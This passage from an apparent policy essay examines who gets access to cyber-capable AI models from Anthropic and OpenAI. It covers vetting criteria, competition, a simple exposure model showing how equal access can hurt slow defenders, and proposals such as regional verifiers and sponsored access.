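Countries outside the Nuclear Suppliers Group have long made a similar complaint. The group coordinates its members' controls on nuclear exports and includes most of the countries that sell reactors and related equipment. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons agreed not to acquire them. In return, Article IV recognises their right to peaceful nuclear energy and commits the treaty's members to sharing technology for it.

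The Non-Aligned Movement, a group of mostly developing countries, has repeatedly argued that suppliers do not keep their side of this bargain. In the final document of its 2006 summit in Havana, the movement complained of "undue restrictions on exports to developing countries of material, equipment and technology" for peaceful purposes. It wanted to replace controls designed by suppliers with universal agreements that every country could help negotiate.

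The suppliers have a strong reply, which is that they formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group because India tested a nuclear device in 1974 using plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. But in 2008 the group agreed to let its members sell civilian nuclear technology to India, which had nuclear weapons and had never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Countries that had joined and kept their promises could reasonably ask why India got an exception. Unexplained differences in access to AI models give people similar reason to suspect that political ties matter more than risk.

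Foreign cyber defenders have a weaker legal claim than the treaty's members, because no treaty promises them access to AI. Their practical claim is stronger in some respects, since a country that can't buy a reactor can generate electricity another way, but a hospital without access to a model may face attackers who have a similar model.

### Credentials that some defenders cannot get

Freelance testers cannot get access to Anthropic's tiers for offensive work or, with a few exceptions, OpenAI's Daybreak Red. The argument for excluding them is that an organisation can supervise its staff and has more to lose if they misuse the model. An employer doesn't always provide much protection, as the thefts at Trenchant show, but a freelancer has no employer to provide any.

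Anthropic's rule is also less strict than it looks. A freelancer could register a company and meet the evidence requirement for a testing firm if the company had a recent credit in the public CVE catalogue for finding a flaw. The owner would have to attest to a background check on themselves. Without such a credit or other accepted proof, a one-person company could not qualify, because Anthropic then requires two certified testers.

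Some of the accepted accreditations are national. CHECK is a British government scheme and FedRAMP an American one, so a testing firm in Kenya is unlikely to hold either. But the firm needs only one form of proof, and researchers almost anywhere can earn a CVE credit. Cost may be a larger barrier, because training and an exam for a respected certificate in offensive security can cost more than $1,000, a much larger share of a tester's salary in Nairobi than in London.

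Because Anthropic prefers evidence it can check online, firms in countries without a searchable registry may wait longer, even if their documents are genuine.

An AI company could accept equivalent local qualifications without lowering its standards. It would have to learn which ones require real skill, which would be slow for a reviewer who doesn't know the country.

### Companies that choose their customers

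OpenAI and Anthropic also sell security products, so some applicants may be their competitors. OpenAI's Codex Security and Anthropic's Claude Security both scan code for flaws and suggest repairs. A start-up building a rival scanner might need a less restricted model from one of the two companies. Anthropic decides which security products customers may build using its models with relaxed safeguards.

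Early access can also affect competition among security firms. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks were using Mythos Preview in April, while many smaller rivals had to wait.

None of this shows that either company has refused an applicant to protect its own sales. Google, which competes directly with Anthropic, was one of Glasswing's first partners. But a rejected competitor would find it very hard to prove unfair treatment, because neither company publishes its refusals.

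The companies can reply that they know their models best and will take much of the blame for misuse. Giving the decision to a government would not necessarily make it fairer, as the June order showed. In its Glasswing announcement, Anthropic suggested that an independent body of public and private organisations might eventually be best placed to run such projects. Six months later, Anthropic still made the decisions on its two lower tiers itself.

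### Wide access, a narrow start or one model for all

OpenAI argues for opening access to as many legitimate defenders as possible, using objective criteria such as identity checks, and for automating access decisions over time. In April, the company said it was neither practical nor appropriate to "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". Fouad Matin, an OpenAI researcher, told reporters that nobody should be "picking winners and losers" in cybersecurity, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users*.

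The company set out its reasoning in a nine-page plan that month. TechInformed reports that the plan rejects both unrestricted release and access for a small chosen group. Attackers already use AI to write malware and deceptive emails, so defenders lose time if they have to wait for an invitation.

OpenAI has been more selective than its argument suggests. It first offered GPT‑5.4‑Cyber only to vetted security vendors, organisations and researchers. Its vague criteria also make it hard to check whether its decisions are objective.

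Anthropic's case for a narrow start depends on timing. A small group could use Mythos Preview to fix important software before attackers had anything similar, and Anthropic could develop safeguards in the meantime. In June the company expected many other developers to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months, or December 2026 at the earliest, and warned that those developers might release them without adequate safeguards.

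The head start over other American developers was much shorter. In AISI tests that eWeek described in May, GPT‑5.5 completed a simulated corporate attack in two of ten attempts and Mythos in three of ten. Ten attempts are too few to show that either model was better. OpenAI was already giving vetted defenders a model with fairly similar skills, on a larger scale. This weakens the case for limiting Mythos to 50 organisations, but it doesn't show that Anthropic could safely have released Mythos to everyone, because public users of GPT‑5.5 still faced its standard safeguards.

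Another view is that everyone should have the same model. If everyone gets an unrestricted model, small defenders have the best tools immediately, without first satisfying a company or a government. Supporters can add that determined attackers will get past safeguards anyway, through jailbreaks or stolen accounts, while honest users obey the restrictions. If everyone gets a restricted model, nobody receives special treatment, but penetration testers lose a useful tool, while criminals may use an open-weight model instead.

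### Why equal access can hurt the slowest defenders

Giving everyone an unrestricted model on the same day treats them equally, but some can act on it faster than others. For illustration, if the model makes it easy to find a previously unknown flaw, attackers might need three days to prepare an attack, while a large bank might need seven days to find and fix the flaw in its systems and a small hospital might need 90.

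Let D be the day an organisation starts work, p the number of days it needs to fix the flaw, A the day attackers get the model and a the number of days they need to prepare. The organisation is exposed for:

E = (D + p) − (A + a) days, or zero if the result is negative

| Who gets the model, and when | Bank exposed | Hospital exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone on day 0 | 4 days | 87 days |
| Bank on day 0; hospital and attackers on day 60 | 0 | 87 days |
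| Bank and hospital on day 0; attackers on day 60 | 0 | 27 days |
| The same, with help that halves the hospital's repair time | 0 | 0 |
| Bank and attackers on day 0; hospital on day 60 | 4 days | 147 days |

When everyone starts at the same time, D and A cancel out and exposure is p − a, so the slowest organisation is exposed for longest. Equal access can leave the hospital worse off than no access, because it would not have been exposed if nobody had the model and nobody found the flaw another way.

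The second row shows why a head start for large firms may not help small ones. The hospital is exposed for as long as before, and attackers who find the bank well protected may attack the hospital instead. The hospital would be better off if the bank shared its finding or their common supplier issued a patch during the first 60 days.

In the last row, attackers steal early access to the restricted model, which the Mythos Preview leak showed is possible. The hospital is then far worse off than under equal access, because it has to wait 60 days before it can start.

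Early access for defenders is therefore most useful when it includes the slow ones, but it helps them only if they can act on it. In May, British financial regulators warned that firms that had neglected basic security were likely to become "progressively more exposed", American Banker reports.

### What could make access fairer

Publishing the criteria is the easiest remedy. It helps qualified applicants prepare and makes inconsistent decisions easier to challenge. OpenAI could publish lists as detailed as Anthropic's. Clear rules can still be unfair to people who cannot meet them, so both companies should also publish approval rates by region and size of organisation. If small African firms had a much lower approval rate, auditors would know to examine those decisions, though the gap would not prove bias because the applications might differ in other ways.

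Small organisations often need sponsored access, in which someone else pays or does the work. In August, Anthropic announced a fund with $35 million in credits for open-source security, starting with a few large grants. Anthropic has since added free scans for open-source projects and a programme that sends engineers and models to defenders of infrastructure such as power grids and water systems. OpenAI's free scanning service had reached more than 1,000 open-source projects by April.

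Credits alone would provide little help. If Anthropic divided $35 million among 200,000 organisations, each would get $175, about the cost of one successful GPT‑6.2 Astra run in AISI's test. A small water company would also need someone to judge which findings matter and install the patches without interrupting the supply. Engineers would therefore probably help it more than credits, but they are much harder to provide on a large scale.

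OpenAI plans to reach hospitals, schools and water utilities through intermediaries, such as firms that manage security for many clients. Anthropic allows something similar through its approved managed services. Small organisations can then get skilled help without having to pass the vetting themselves. But an intruder who takes over one such firm may reach all its clients. These firms commonly use remote-management tools, and TechInformed cites a report by the security company Guardz in which abuse of such tools made up 26% of detected threats. An intermediary should therefore meet stricter security requirements than an organisation that protects only itself.

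Sharing findings costs less than sharing a model and spreads less offensive capability. AI companies could require partners to report any flaw in shared software to its maker within a few days, instead of letting them choose whether to report it. Once a patch existed, industry groups could warn small users in plain language. But attackers can study a patch to learn what it fixes and then attack those who haven't installed it. A hospital that is slow to install updates may benefit more from help installing them than from hearing about them earlier.

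Regional verifiers could address some of the problems with nationality and credentials. A national cybersecurity agency or a trusted industry body would check local registries and certificates and then vouch for an applicant, while the AI company kept the final decision. A verifier in Nairobi would know better than a reviewer in San Francisco which Kenyan firms do real testing.

Verifiers could also favour friends, exclude domestic critics or approve a front for their own intelligence service. An AI company would need to recheck a random sample of each verifier's approvals and stop relying on verifiers that performed badly. In countries where it trusted no official body, it could use an international association instead. Even a good verifier could not overrule an American export order, so foreign defenders would still need an alternative to any single American model.
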